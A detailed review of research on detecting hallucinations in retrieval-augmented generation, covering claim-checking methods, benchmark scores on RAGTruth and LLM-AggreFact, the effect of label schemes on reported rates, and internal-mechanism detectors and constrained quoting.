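RefChecker's best pairing, in which Claude 2 extracted the triplets and GPT-4 checked them, ranked the seven chatbots much as people did. For single answers, the correlation between its hallucination rates and the human ones was 0.84 with zero context, but only 0.53 with noisy context and 0.61 with accurate context. An automatic ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than the hallucination rate for a single answer.

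### Blanking out the fact

Hu and colleagues also tested whether checkers followed the instruction to ignore their own knowledge. They took triplets from answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo and had GPT-4-Turbo replace the matching subject or object in the reference with "####". This removed the fact, so the correct label was neutral. The table shows how often each checker chose neutral, and the ranges cover the two sets of answers.

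| Setting | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | RoBERTa-NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero context | 40–43% | 9–11% | 34–42% |
| Noisy context | 28–35% | 9–20% | 80% |
| Accurate context | 53–56% | 11–13% | 54–63% |

Claude 2 labelled around 60% of the claims as entailed in every setting, although the text that would have supported them was missing. GPT-4 did the same for 59% to 66% of claims with noisy context. (One RoBERTa-NLI figure is doubtful: the three label shares behind the 63% add up to 106%.)

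The test has a weakness because GPT-4-Turbo did the blanking. Retrieved passages often repeat each other, and if the model missed one copy of a fact, entailment was still the right answer. That probably doesn't explain much of the result, since RoBERTa-NLI worked from the same masked passages and found support for only 9% of the claims. RoBERTa-NLI also doesn't simply choose neutral most of the time. It was 78% accurate on the unmasked noisy-context claims, of which only 13% were neutral, so it can't have labelled more than about a third of them neutral.

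Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 and Claude 2 rely more on memory when the context is very long, or that RoBERTa-NLI is worse at recalling facts. If the second explanation is right, being worse at recalling facts helps a model judge whether a passage supports a claim.

### Why neutral is the hardest label

Entailment and contradiction each depend on something in the passage, but a claim is neutral only if nothing in the passage settles it. To assign that label, a checker has to compare the claim with the whole passage and ignore anything else it has memorized. The label tends to shift to contradiction if the claim conflicts with the checker's memory, and to entailment if the claim matches it, as it might for a football fan checking the claim about Thierry Henry's World Cup win.

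Of the 2,622 triplets that people labelled neutral using the unmasked references, Claude 2 labelled 226 neutral, 566 entailed and 1,830 contradicted. Hu and colleagues attribute this to its internal knowledge, but treating anything unmentioned as false would produce the same pattern. The masking test is better evidence that a checker is using memory, because treating unmentioned claims as false would not lead it to find support in a passage from which the relevant fact has been removed.

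These mistakes alone would add 39 percentage points to the pooled contradiction share with zero context, but only about five points with accurate context. A study that used Claude 2 as its checker could therefore have greatly exaggerated how much context reduces contradictions.

### How the number of labels changes the rate

Many checkers output only "supported" or "not supported", which merges neutral with contradiction. Claude 2 labels 9% of its 2,622 neutral claims correctly under three-way scoring, but 78% under two-way scoring, where calling a neutral claim contradicted counts as a correct "not supported".

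The choice also affects a study's reported hallucination rate. In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, people label 80 entailed, 14 neutral and 6 contradicted. Checker A mislabels ten of the neutral claims as contradicted, and checker B mislabels ten of them as entailed. Neither makes any other mistake.

| Who labels | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted | Rate if all unsupported claims count | Rate if only contradictions count |
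|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 14 | 6 | 20% | 6% |
| Checker A | 80 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 16% |
| Checker B | 90 | 4 | 6 | 10% | 6% |

Checker A looks perfect in a study that counts every unsupported claim, and checker B looks perfect in one that counts only contradictions. Without all three labels, a reader can't tell which kind of checker produced the figure.

*InFi-Check* (2026) reports scores for the same models with four labels and with two. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the labels) was 81.8% with four labels and 90.0% with two. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 went from 74.1% to 87.3%. Some of the rise comes simply from having fewer labels, since guessing scores 25% with four and 50% with two. GPT-4o correctly labelled 94.7% of the extrinsic errors, the category closest to neutral, but only 51.1% of "discourse" errors, which concern how statements connect.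 So neutral claims are not the main difficulty for every checker on every dataset.

### The standing on LLM-AggreFact

The most widely used test of checkers has two labels. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes a benchmark that combines 11 datasets. Each item consists of a document, a claim and an expert's judgement of whether the document supports the claim. Most of the recent results are balanced accuracies, for which *HalluGuard* (2025) gives the formula

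$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

If "supported" is the positive label, the first fraction is the share of supported claims the checker accepts, and the second is the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepts every claim scores 50%.

The benchmark comes from *MiniCheck*, which describes small checkers trained on synthetic examples created with GPT-4's help. These checkers matched GPT-4's performance at 1/400 of the cost. Cost matters because checking one answer can require dozens of comparisons. Running the whole benchmark cost as much as $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model on local hardware.

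Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-MiniCheck*, a descendant of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters, led the leaderboard with 77.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a current model. *HalluGuard* lists the open-weight model Qwen3-32B at 77.6%. In November 2026, *GauntletScore* reported an average of 79.5%, level with the best published checkers. That is a gain of only about two points over a period in which language models improved greatly. Scores also vary widely by dataset. *GauntletScore* reached 90.6% on REVEAL but 60.0% on ExpertQA, only ten points better than guessing.

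Prompted models do better than specially trained checkers in some comparisons. Wizwand's *Binary Fact-checking on MediaSum*, which collects results on one set of claims, lists macro-F1 scores of 85.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 80.2 for GPT-5, against 75.8 for AlignScore and 74.3 for MiniCheck.

A balanced accuracy near 80% is less useful for measuring hallucination than it sounds. Suppose a checker is right about 80% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported ones. If the true share of unsupported claims is $r$, the checker will report

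$$0.8\,r + 0.2\,(1-r).$$

Suppose a checker correctly labels 80% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported ones. If 5% of a model's claims are unsupported, the checker reports a rate of 23%, and most of the claims it flags are fine. If 20% of another model's claims are unsupported, it reports 32%. The second model's true rate is four times the first's, but its reported rate is less than 50% higher. Checkers that mostly miss unsupported claims, or mostly flag supported ones, distort the rate differently, but low hallucination rates are still the hardest to measure, and a good model given an accurate document should have a low rate.

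### Claims that are true but missing from the source

Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested whether models can judge support and truth at the same time. They added short descriptions of people and places to correct news summaries. In a summary that mentions a hospital in Belfast, adding "a city of the United Kingdom" made a "factual hallucination", which is true but absent from the article, while adding "a city in America" made a non-factual one. About a third of the 1,336 summaries contain a factual hallucination, a third contain a non-factual one, and a third have no addition.

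GPT-4o sorted the summaries into the three groups with an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Its best result was 0.50, using a method that first looked for evidence in the article and then retrieved outside knowledge to fill the gaps. Using a larger judge helped only up to a point. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters did no better than the version with 32 billion.

Qi and colleagues examined 30 mistakes that GPT-4o made on factual hallucinations when prompted to reason step by step. In 63% of them, GPT-4o found no hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed that the added phrase came from the article. The two-stage retrieval method corrected 58% of those misses. The percentages are rough with only 30 cases, but the pattern fits the masking test, where true statements were also judged supported when the source didn't support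 them.

The task may be harsher than ordinary checking. Many editors would accept an aside that places Belfast in the United Kingdom as background, and every inserted error has the same grammatical form. Both Belfast phrases could also count as neutral under a strict reading if the article never gives the city's country. The phrases differ in whether they are true, so a low score here partly reflects confusion between whether a claim is true and whether the article supports it. A checker that judges only support never has to answer both questions together.

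### Similarity is a weak substitute for support

Some detectors don't ask a language model for a verdict. In *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shen (2026) turned the question, the passages and each sentence of the answer into vectors, and linked items whose vectors were similar enough. An answer sentence with no link to any passage counted as a sign of hallucination. Shen used 5,767 answers by six models from the question-answering part of RAGTruth, the collection with human-marked errors.

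The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Shen's full method scored 0.556, lower than the 0.589 from the share of linked sentences alone. A hallucinated Llama 2 answer about a SIM card had no links, as intended. But a GPT-4 answer about cleaning a keyboard got a perfect score, because its unsupported instruction closely followed the wording of the passages.

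Shen also reports that the signal was reversed for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, whose hallucinated answers looked better connected than their clean ones. This finding is fragile because the full split between model families appears at only one of the five similarity thresholds tested. At the two highest thresholds, clean answers scored better for all six models. GPT-4 also hallucinated in only 4.4% of its answers, which would be about six of the 146 in the test set.

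A checker that relies on text similarity will tend to label contradictions as support, which would explain the poor overall score. For example, "born in 1977" and "born in 1931" contradict each other but are nearly identical as text.

RT4CHART compares meaning claim by claim and does much better. On RAGTruth++, a set of 408 relabelled RAGTruth answers, it spotted answers containing a hallucination with an F1 of 0.776 (precision 0.845, recall 0.718). On RAGTruth-Enhance, 2,675 answers whose labels Yu and colleagues revised themselves, its F1 was 0.845. They describe the first result as 83% better than the strongest rival detector, which scored 0.424, but a single plain prompt to GPT-4o mini, the model RT4CHART uses, scored 0.727. Splitting the answer into claims helps more with locating the error, where RT4CHART's F1 was 0.404 against 0.081 for the plain prompt.

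Automatic checkers still have trouble assigning the three labels. RT4CHART's F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance fell to 0.496 when the task was to find answers that contradict their context rather than answers with any kind of hallucination, and it found only 41% of the contradictions. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the open-weight model GLM-4.7 raised the overall F1 on RAGTruth++ to 0.887 but lowered it to 0.795 on RAGTruth-Enhance, where about a third of the alarms were false. Comparing rates from two studies therefore requires knowing which model judged the answers in each.

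The labels used to test checkers are uncertain too. The original annotators marked 86 hallucinated stretches of text in the 408 answers, and later annotators marked 865. For RAGTruth-Enhance, Yu and colleagues reviewed only the answers on which a language model disagreed with the old labels. They spot-checked 70 of the rest and found over 98% correct, but the procedure could still favour detectors that work like that model.

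### When experts disagree about the label

SciHal 2025 was a competition to check claims from Scopus AI, the publisher Elsevier's research assistant. *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,592 claims from answers to 488 research questions, each paired with the abstracts the assistant had retrieved. A language model had inserted errors into 65% of the claims to balance the labels.

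The main task used entailment, contradiction and "unverifiable", which corresponds to neutral. A second task divided these into eight:

| Main label | Finer labels |
|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment |
| Unverifiable | Related to the abstracts; unrelated to them |
| Contradiction | Wrong entity; wrong number; opposite meaning; missing information; misinterpretation |

The contradiction label is broader here than in RefChecker. For example, if an abstract reports that exercise can reduce the risk of heart disease by 30%, the claim that exercise eliminates the risk counts as a misinterpretation and therefore a contradiction. The entailment label is narrower, because a claim counts as entailed only if no abstract contradicts it.

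The competition's best entry scored 0.62 on the three-label task, and the leaders tied at 0.47 on the eight-label task, measured by F1 averaged over the labels in proportion to their frequency. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which combined three small entailment models further trained on the competition's data. On the half of the test data open to competitors, it scored 0.60, against 0.49 for a prompted DeepSeek-R1 and 0.43 for GPT-4o. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to split each claim into parts lowered its score to 0.44. It tended to reject a whole claim over one unsupported detail, where the experts had accepted the claim's general sense.

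The test set contains only claims on which an expert and Elsevier's own language-model detector had disagreed. The organisers had therefore removed the cases that were easy for a language model, so these scores don't show that prompted models are bad at ordinary claims.

The experts also disagreed with each other. On the hard half of the data, two of them chose the same label for 55% of claims, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.30. They agreed least on "unverifiable". Scoring one expert against the other as the competition entries were scored gives an F1 of about 0.54, below the winning program's 0.62. The comparison is loose because a third expert settled the final labels after seeing the first two experts' reasons. Still, a program will have trouble learning to separate labels that experts apply differently.

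Schopf and colleagues found that annotators had given different labels to near-identical claims. When a claim included something absent from the abstracts, annotators sometimes marked it unverifiable and sometimes contradicted, with almost the same justification. A model trained on such data can learn the annotators' labeling habits, while a prompted model has only the written definitions. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces Vectara's FaithJudge, which gives a prompted judge human-annotated examples of hallucinations.

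Better labels may require more than one round of review. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a benchmark for checking AI-written research reports. Experts audit and revise the benchmark's labels over several rounds, and their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three additional rounds.

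## RAGTruth: unsupported and conflicting text in ordinary retrieval answers

RAGTruth is a collection of ordinary model answers in which people marked the exact words that departed from the supplied text. Developers often use it to test automatic checkers. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it because most earlier collections were either small or full of errors that researchers had deliberately provoked. They did not select for hard questions, as the RefChecker project had, or alter the passages, so RAGTruth is better evidence of how often models depart from a text in normal use, at least for models from 2023.

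### Three tasks and six models

The collection has 2,965 inputs, divided among three tasks:

- **Question answering (989 inputs).** Each input is an everyday question from MS MARCO with three retrieved passages. The prompt told the model to keep strictly to the passages, and to reply that it was unable to answer if they lacked the information.
- **Data-to-text writing (1,033 inputs).** The model received a Yelp record for a restaurant or nightlife business, with fields such as parking and reservations and up to three customer reviews. It had to write an overview of 100 to 200 words without making anything up.
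- **Summarization (943 inputs).** Two thirds of the news articles came from an older collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories, and the rest were recent.

Only the first task uses search results, some of which are irrelevant. The business records and articles are closer to what RefChecker calls accurate context.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 each responded to every input, which produced 17,790 answers. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field independently marked each answer, and a third reviewed it if their markings differed considerably. In 91.8% of cases, the two agreed on whether an answer contained a departure, and in 78.8% they agreed on the exact stretch of text. Given how common departures were, the annotators would agree by chance about 51% of the time on whether an answer contained one, so the score corrected for chance is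 roughly 0.83.

RAGTruth's original hallucination rates are best read as lower limits. Its annotators marked only unsupported or conflicting text, and everything else counts as supported, so any hallucination they missed makes the models look more faithful. They seem to have missed many. Later annotators marked ten times as many stretches in 408 of the answers, and a wider revision by Yu and colleagues raised the number of hallucination cases in the test set to about 1.68 times the original count.

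### Four kinds of departure

The annotators sorted each marked stretch into one of four types. Niu and colleagues give these examples:

| Type | Supplied text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of 500 injured people reached Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted them |
| Subtle conflict | The law denies protection to "disparaging" trademarks | The law prohibits "disqualified" trademarks |
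| Evident baseless information | A couple divorced in 1968 | They divorced in 1968 but later reconciled |
| Subtle baseless information | A restaurant has an "amazing happy hour" | Happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

RAGTruth's conflict category corresponds to contradiction and its baseless information category to neutral, though the match is loose for the subtle types. In one example, a reviewer complained that a restaurant was always crowded, and the model wrote that it was "located in a crowded area". Niu and colleagues list this as a subtle conflict, but a strict reader would call the claim neutral because a crowded restaurant may well be in a crowded area.

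The distinction between evident and subtle is also unclear. Subtle baseless information is supposed to mean inferences and sentiments that are hard to verify, but a phone call would verify the happy-hour times. The evident cases, meanwhile, include a claim that a restaurant offers delivery when its record mentions only takeout. The broad split between conflict and baseless information is more dependable than the four-way split.

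Niu and colleagues also marked unsupported text that might be true, reasoning that models often get detailed facts wrong and usually aren't allowed to add any in RAG systems. They gave these spans an extra tag, which appears on 13.5% of all marked spans but 29% of those in question answering, where models have the most general knowledge to draw on.

One such case is a Llama 2 answer about how to use sesame seeds, which Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduce in full in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*. The first passage mentions that people can make their own sesame milk, but not how. The answer includes instructions to grind the seeds into a fine powder and mix them with water or other liquids, and cites the second passage, which is about toasting seeds in a pan. The annotator noted that the method might be correct but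 isn't directly stated in the passages.

The claim is neutral, and it may be good advice. The citation is worse, since a reader who follows it to check the recipe will find a passage that doesn't mention milk. The same answer recommends sesame seeds in breads and muffins and as a garnish for soup, and cites the first passage for both, though it contains neither. The note doesn't mention these suggestions. The answer lists ten uses, then ends with a statement that the model is unable to answer from the passages.

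### How often the models departed from the text

Overall, 43% of the answers contained at least one marked stretch. Dividing the counts that Niu and colleagues give for each model by the number of inputs produces these rates:

| Model | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summarization | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8% | 26% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 4–5% | 28% | 8% | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 86% | 46% | 62% |
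| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 95% | 31% | 57% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32% | 84% | 22% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 93% | 65% | 66% |
| All models | 29% | 69% | 30% | 43% |

(GPT-4 has a range because the published counts for question answering differ by six answers.)

These figures can't be compared directly with RefChecker's, which are shares of claims. Answers here average 130 words, and one that long may contain a dozen claims, but a single unsupported or conflicting claim is enough for the whole answer to be counted in the table.

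Baseless information was much more common than conflicting information in RAGTruth, especially in question answering. In RefChecker's noisy setting, which also used MS MARCO questions, contradictions were about as common as neutral claims. RefChecker kept questions that models had already got wrong, which could explain some of the difference.

GPT-4 had the fewest stretches of text marked as hallucinated, 485 against 533 for GPT-3.5, and Niu and colleagues describe it as the model that hallucinated least. But the two models had almost the same number of answers containing marked stretches, and GPT-4 had more stretches per hundred words in data-to-text writing and summarization.

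Many of the stretches marked as hallucinated in GPT-4's data-to-text writing came from empty fields. When a business record has no value for Wi-Fi, for example, a model may write that the place has no Wi-Fi. Niu and colleagues counted this as baseless, because a real "no" appears in the records as "False" or "No". Such cases account for 209 of GPT-4's 354 marked stretches, but only 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. Without them, GPT-4 would have 145 and GPT-3.5 would have 315. The rule is sensible, since an unknown value isn't a negative value, but it makes the two models look much closer on this task than they otherwise would.

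### Length, structure and position

Answers based on structured business records had by far the most stretches of unsupported or conflicting text. Models had particular trouble turning fields for opening times and attributes into sentences. In the other two tasks, the number of such stretches per hundred words fell steadily from the 7B Llama 2 model to the 70B model, but the larger models didn't reliably do better with business records.

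Longer answers contained more departures. In question answering and summarization, departures clustered toward the end of the answer. In data-to-text writing, more of them came in the first half, where models tended to describe the business's attributes.

The length of the supplied text mattered only in summarization. Answers averaged 0.29 marked stretches for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest third, while averages for the other tasks stayed flat. Niu and colleagues suggest that longer articles are harder to understand, whereas longer business records and passages stay easy to follow because they are more structured. A simpler explanation, which probably accounts for part of the increase, is that longer articles led to longer summaries. The prompt limited each summary to a quarter of the article's length, up to 200 words, so a 300-word article allowed 75 words and an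 800-word article allowed 200.

Answers based on recent news articles departed from the source no more often than answers based on old ones (28% against 31%). The recent articles were shorter, so the comparison doesn't show whether familiarity with a story helps a model stay faithful to the source.

### What happens inside the model

Marked answers alone can't show why a model with the right passage in its prompt would write something else. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason in the internal computations of Llama 2 7B, using RAGTruth's training answers.

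The model represents each token as a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector twice. First, a set of attention heads brings in information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the heavily weighted tokens contribute most. Then a feed-forward network computes a further addition from the token's own vector alone. For token $n$ in layer $l$, with heads numbered $h$,

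$$x_n^{\text{mid},l} = x_n^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}, \qquad x_n^{l} = x_n^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l\left(x_n^{\text{mid},l}\right).$$

The vector that leaves the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token.

Some attention heads mostly copy. When such a head gives a word a large weight, it makes the model more likely to output that word. According to earlier research, feed-forward networks hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Sun and colleagues therefore expected a model to depart from the passages when its copying heads contribute too little and its feed-forward networks too much, and they devised a score for each contribution.

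The **external context score** estimates how much a head's contribution from the passages shows up in the answer:

1. For each answer token, find the 10% of context tokens to which the head gives the most weight.
2. Average the last-layer vectors of those context tokens. Call the result $e$.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between $e$ and the answer token's own last-layer vector $x_n^L$:

$$\mathcal{E}_n^{l,h} = \cos\left(e,\, x_n^L\right).$$

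4. Average over all tokens in the answer.

The **parametric knowledge score** estimates how much a feed-forward network adds:

1. Take the token's vector just before and just after the network.
2. Convert both into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had stopped at that point. Researchers call this technique the logit lens.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if they are identical:

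$$\mathcal{P}_n^{l} = \text{JSD}\left(q(x_n^{\text{mid},l}) \,\|\, q(x_n^{l})\right).$$

4. Average over all tokens in the answer.

In the Kathmandu example, a feed-forward network that moved a lot of probability from "drove" to "airlifted" would get a high score. It would get the same score for moving the probability back, because the divergence measures the size of a change, not whether it was right.

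### Copying heads and memory in hallucinated answers

The results for both scores matched what Sun and colleagues expected. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher external context score on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. The gap tended to be larger for heads that copy more (a correlation of 0.41). In the later layers, feed-forward networks had higher parametric knowledge scores on hallucinated answers.

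The context result follows partly from how the score is defined. If an answer contains something the passages don't, its vectors tend to be less similar to the passages' vectors, whatever the cause. That would explain why nearly every head shows the effect, not only the copying heads.

Sun and colleagues also asked whether the heads had missed the relevant passage or the model had failed to use it. They took hallucinated answers, found the part of the context that received the most attention, and had GPT-4o judge whether it was relevant to the error. It was in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model usually finds the right information but loses it before the output. This makes good sense for conflicts, where some sentence in the context contradicts the answer, but less for baseless claims, the more common kind in RAGTruth, because the context may contain no relevant sentence.

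Another comparison gives some reason to doubt that memory itself causes hallucinations. Sun and colleagues selected questions that Llama 2 could answer correctly without passages. When the model answered them with passages, its copying heads used the context more than they did in hallucinated answers, and its feed-forward networks added less. Knowing the answer apparently didn't lead the model to ignore the text. But all the answers to these questions in the comparison were truthful, so the difference may only be one between truthful and hallucinated answers. A better comparison would have used truthful answers to questions the model couldn't answer without passages.

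### Is the evidence causal?

To test for causation, Sun and colleagues altered the model's internal computation as it processed truthful answers. In one test, they replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise. In another, they multiplied the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten. For comparison, they made the same changes to nearby heads in the same layers and to neighbouring networks. In both tests, the probability of the truthful answer fell significantly more when they changed the suspected components than when they changed the neighbouring ones.

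So these parts matter for producing a truthful answer, but the experiment doesn't show that they cause the hallucinations seen in normal use. Multiplying a network's output by ten is a drastic change, and a lower probability for the right answer is not itself a hallucination.

A second intervention, a method called AARF, tried to reduce hallucinations. Whenever the two scores indicated a likely hallucination during generation, AARF amplified the copying heads and damped the feed-forward networks. On RAGTruth it multiplied the heads' output by 5 and the networks' by 0.2. GPT-4o somewhat preferred the adjusted answers to ordinary ones, but the judging wasn't blind, because the prompt labelled the answers "AARF" and "Baseline". If the result holds up, it is better evidence of cause than the noise experiment, because AARF reduces hallucinations, while the noise only damaged good answers.

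Subtracting a weighted sum of the context scores from a weighted sum of the knowledge scores also gives a hallucination detector. On RAGTruth, the better of its two versions reached an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, 0.82 for Llama 2 13B and 0.75 for Llama 3 8B. Most of this performance comes from the context scores, which alone reached 0.71 for Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.62 for the knowledge scores alone.

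The best settings used between one and eleven copying heads, depending on the model. For Llama 3 8B, one version used 30 of the 32 feed-forward networks, which is hard to call a specialised group. Sun and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters. They also assumed throughout that the passages were correct, whereas deliberately false passages create a different conflict between text and memory.

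### Tracing a claim back to its sources

The sesame-milk answer comes from a study that traces influence more directly. Hu, Li and colleagues don't measure whether the answer resembles the context. Their detector works backward from each generated token, layer by layer, and divides the credit for it among all the earlier tokens. The method, layer-wise relevance propagation, keeps the total credit (nearly) constant from one layer to the next. The detector then builds a graph:

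1. It splits the passages into sentences and the answer into lines, and keeps only content words such as nouns, verbs, names and negations.
2. For each answer line, it averages the credit that the line's content words assign to each earlier word.
3. It links the line to an earlier fragment with a strength equal to the highest credit of any content word in that fragment.
4. It keeps the strongest links and passes the line, together with its sources, to a fine-tuned version of the small checker AlignScore.
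5. It flags the answer if the share of suspicious lines exceeds a chosen limit.

The line about sesame milk drew mostly on the first and third passages and the answer's own earlier lines, and drew little on the second passage, which it cited. Hu, Li and colleagues report that hallucinated lines in general depend more on what the model has already written and less on the passages. They attribute this to the model choosing a factual detail the way it chooses a connecting word like "which", based mainly on the words just before it. That would also fit the clustering of departures toward the end of answers, where the model has more of its own text to build on.

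The links seem to reflect what the model used. In a test on 100 samples, removing the fragments with the most credit changed the model's output far more than removing those with the least. This is causal evidence about which text influenced a line, but the evidence linking unusual influences to hallucination is correlational.

On RAGTruth's question-answering task, the detector reached an F1 of 76.6% for Llama 2 7B and 81.8% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 73.5% and 75.9% for the best earlier method. The 81.8% may overstate the detector's performance. The discussion of its settings suggests that F1 was calculated with correct answers as the positive class, and 590 of the 989 Llama 2 13B answers are correct. A program that labelled every answer correct would then score about 75%. The method is also slow because it has to trace every generated token back through the network.

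### A faster test on easier examples

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, aimed for speed. Their monitor averages the model's internal vectors for the eight most distinctive tokens of an answer, which gives a single vector $a$. A separate small model turns the evidence into another vector, $d$, after an adjustment that puts both in the same space. The monitor then computes the Mahalanobis distance between them,

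$$D = \sqrt{(a-d)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-d)},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how much the vectors normally vary in each direction. A gap in a direction that rarely varies counts for more. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the answer.

The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.942 in under a millisecond with Llama 3 8B on biomedical questions from PubMedQA. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, reached 0.948 but took more than five seconds.

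These scores are much higher than any Sun and colleagues obtained on RAGTruth, but the test was easier. Yu, Xing and Han created their unsupported cases by swapping in contradictory evidence, whereas RAGTruth contains errors the models made themselves, often a few words in an otherwise good answer. SAPLMA, an older detector that both studies tested on Llama 3 8B, scored 0.71 on RAGTruth and 0.88 on PubMedQA, which gives a rough idea of the difference in difficulty.

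A harder version of the test included evidence that was on topic but incomplete, and the neutral label was again the hardest to assign. The monitor had the most trouble with such evidence on multi-step questions from HotpotQA. For Qwen 2.5, the AUROC was 0.99 for distinguishing supported answers from contradicted ones, but 0.84 for distinguishing supported answers from partly supported ones.

In one example, the evidence was only that researchers evaluated a therapy in 100 patients, but the answer was that the therapy reduces mortality. The monitor rejected the answer. Yu, Xing and Han list this as a false alarm, but by the usual definitions the claim is neutral and the rejection is correct. They also point out that the monitor checks whether an answer follows the evidence, so it would approve a faithful answer based on a poisoned document. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.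 The method needs access to a model's internal vectors, so it can't directly check a closed model such as GPT-4.

Researchers still use RAGTruth. *LUMINA* (2025) describes a detector built around the same two signals as ReDeEP and includes results for the Llama 3 answers that Sun and colleagues had added to the collection. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses RAGTruth as a test. Detectors from 2026 are therefore being tested on the mistakes of models from 2023 and 2024, and those that do well may not do as well on the rarer and perhaps subtler mistakes of current models.

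### Forcing the model to copy

A hallucination detector can help choose the better of two generated answers. Niu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth's labels and had it choose between answers from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Choosing at random gave a hallucination rate of 52.4%. Choosing the answer with fewer spans flagged as hallucinated lowered it to 41.1%, and accepting only answers with no flagged spans lowered it to 19.3%. The last figure covers only the 328 of 450 test inputs for which at least one answer passed, so some of the improvement comes from dropping inputs that were probably harder.

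*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) constrains the model while it writes, so that anything it presents as a quotation must be an exact copy of text in the context. The motivating case is aircraft maintenance, where a technician has to follow the approved manual exactly. RefChecker had already found that claims which copy more of the context are more often supported.

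The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. From then on, the software allows only tokens that continue an unbroken run of text from one of the passages, or a closing bracket. If $p(v)$ is the probability that the model would normally give token $v$, and $A$ is the set of permitted tokens, each permitted token gets the new probability

$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)},$$

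and every other token gets a probability of zero. Suppose a passage dates the start of the Space Race to August 2, 1955. Once the model has written "The Space Race began on [August", it can continue with "2" but not with "3", unless another passage contains "August 3". After the closing bracket it writes freely again.

Signé and colleagues compared this with SEMQA, which has the model put quotations in brackets but doesn't force them to be exact. The table averages results over four sets of questions. "Exact match" means the quoted text was identical to the reference answer.

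| Model | Verbatim quotes, SEMQA | Verbatim quotes, forced copying | Exact match, SEMQA | Exact match, forced copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 100.0% | 20.1% | 21.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 63.9% | 98.5% | 24.1% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.1% | 100.0% | 32.8% | 32.6% |

Without the constraint, many of the quotations did not appear in the source. On one set of medical questions, only 37% of Mistral Nemo's did. With the constraint, nearly all quotations appeared in the source. The exceptions seem to come from tokens that combine the bracket with the next letter, such as "[S", which do not switch the constraint on. The constraint also slows answers down. On the same medical questions, they took more than six seconds, compared with about two for SEMQA.

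Exact match barely changed for two of the three models. Exact-match scores are low partly because the reference answers in one set are full free-form sentences, which a quotation is unlikely to match. The constraint ensures that the quoted words are genuine, but the model can still choose the wrong words to quote.

The constraint would still allow one of the errors in RAGTruth. A passage about ultrasounds says that 3D scans are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and that the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks. A model answered that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks, which the annotators marked as an evident conflict. A model under the constraint could make the same mistake, because the words "between 20 and 32 weeks" appear in the passage and it could put them in brackets.

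The brackets don't protect against errors in the text outside them. A model could quote the passage's remark about making sesame milk and then add the grinding instructions in its own words, and a reader who sees the brackets might trust the whole sentence. Quoting would also repeat any error in the maintenance manual to the technician word for word.

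## RAGChecker: separating unsupported claims from wrong ones

RAGTruth's labels show whether the supplied text supports an answer, but not whether the answer is true. Checking that requires a second comparison, with an answer known to be correct. RAGChecker, software by Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), automates both comparisons. It reuses RefChecker's method of extracting claims and checking them, with Llama 3 70B used for both steps.

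### Two checks for every claim

RAGChecker splits a model's answer into claims and compares each one with the retrieved passages and with a reference answer. Let $M$ be the set of claims in the model's answer, $S$ the claims that at least one passage supports, and $C$ the claims that the reference answer supports. RAGChecker treats the claims in $C$ as correct and all others as incorrect.

| Metric | What it counts | Formula |
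|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Claims that a passage supports | $\lvert S\rvert / \lvert M\rvert$ |
| Hallucination | Unsupported and incorrect claims | $\lvert M \setminus (S \cup C)\rvert / \lvert M\rvert$ |
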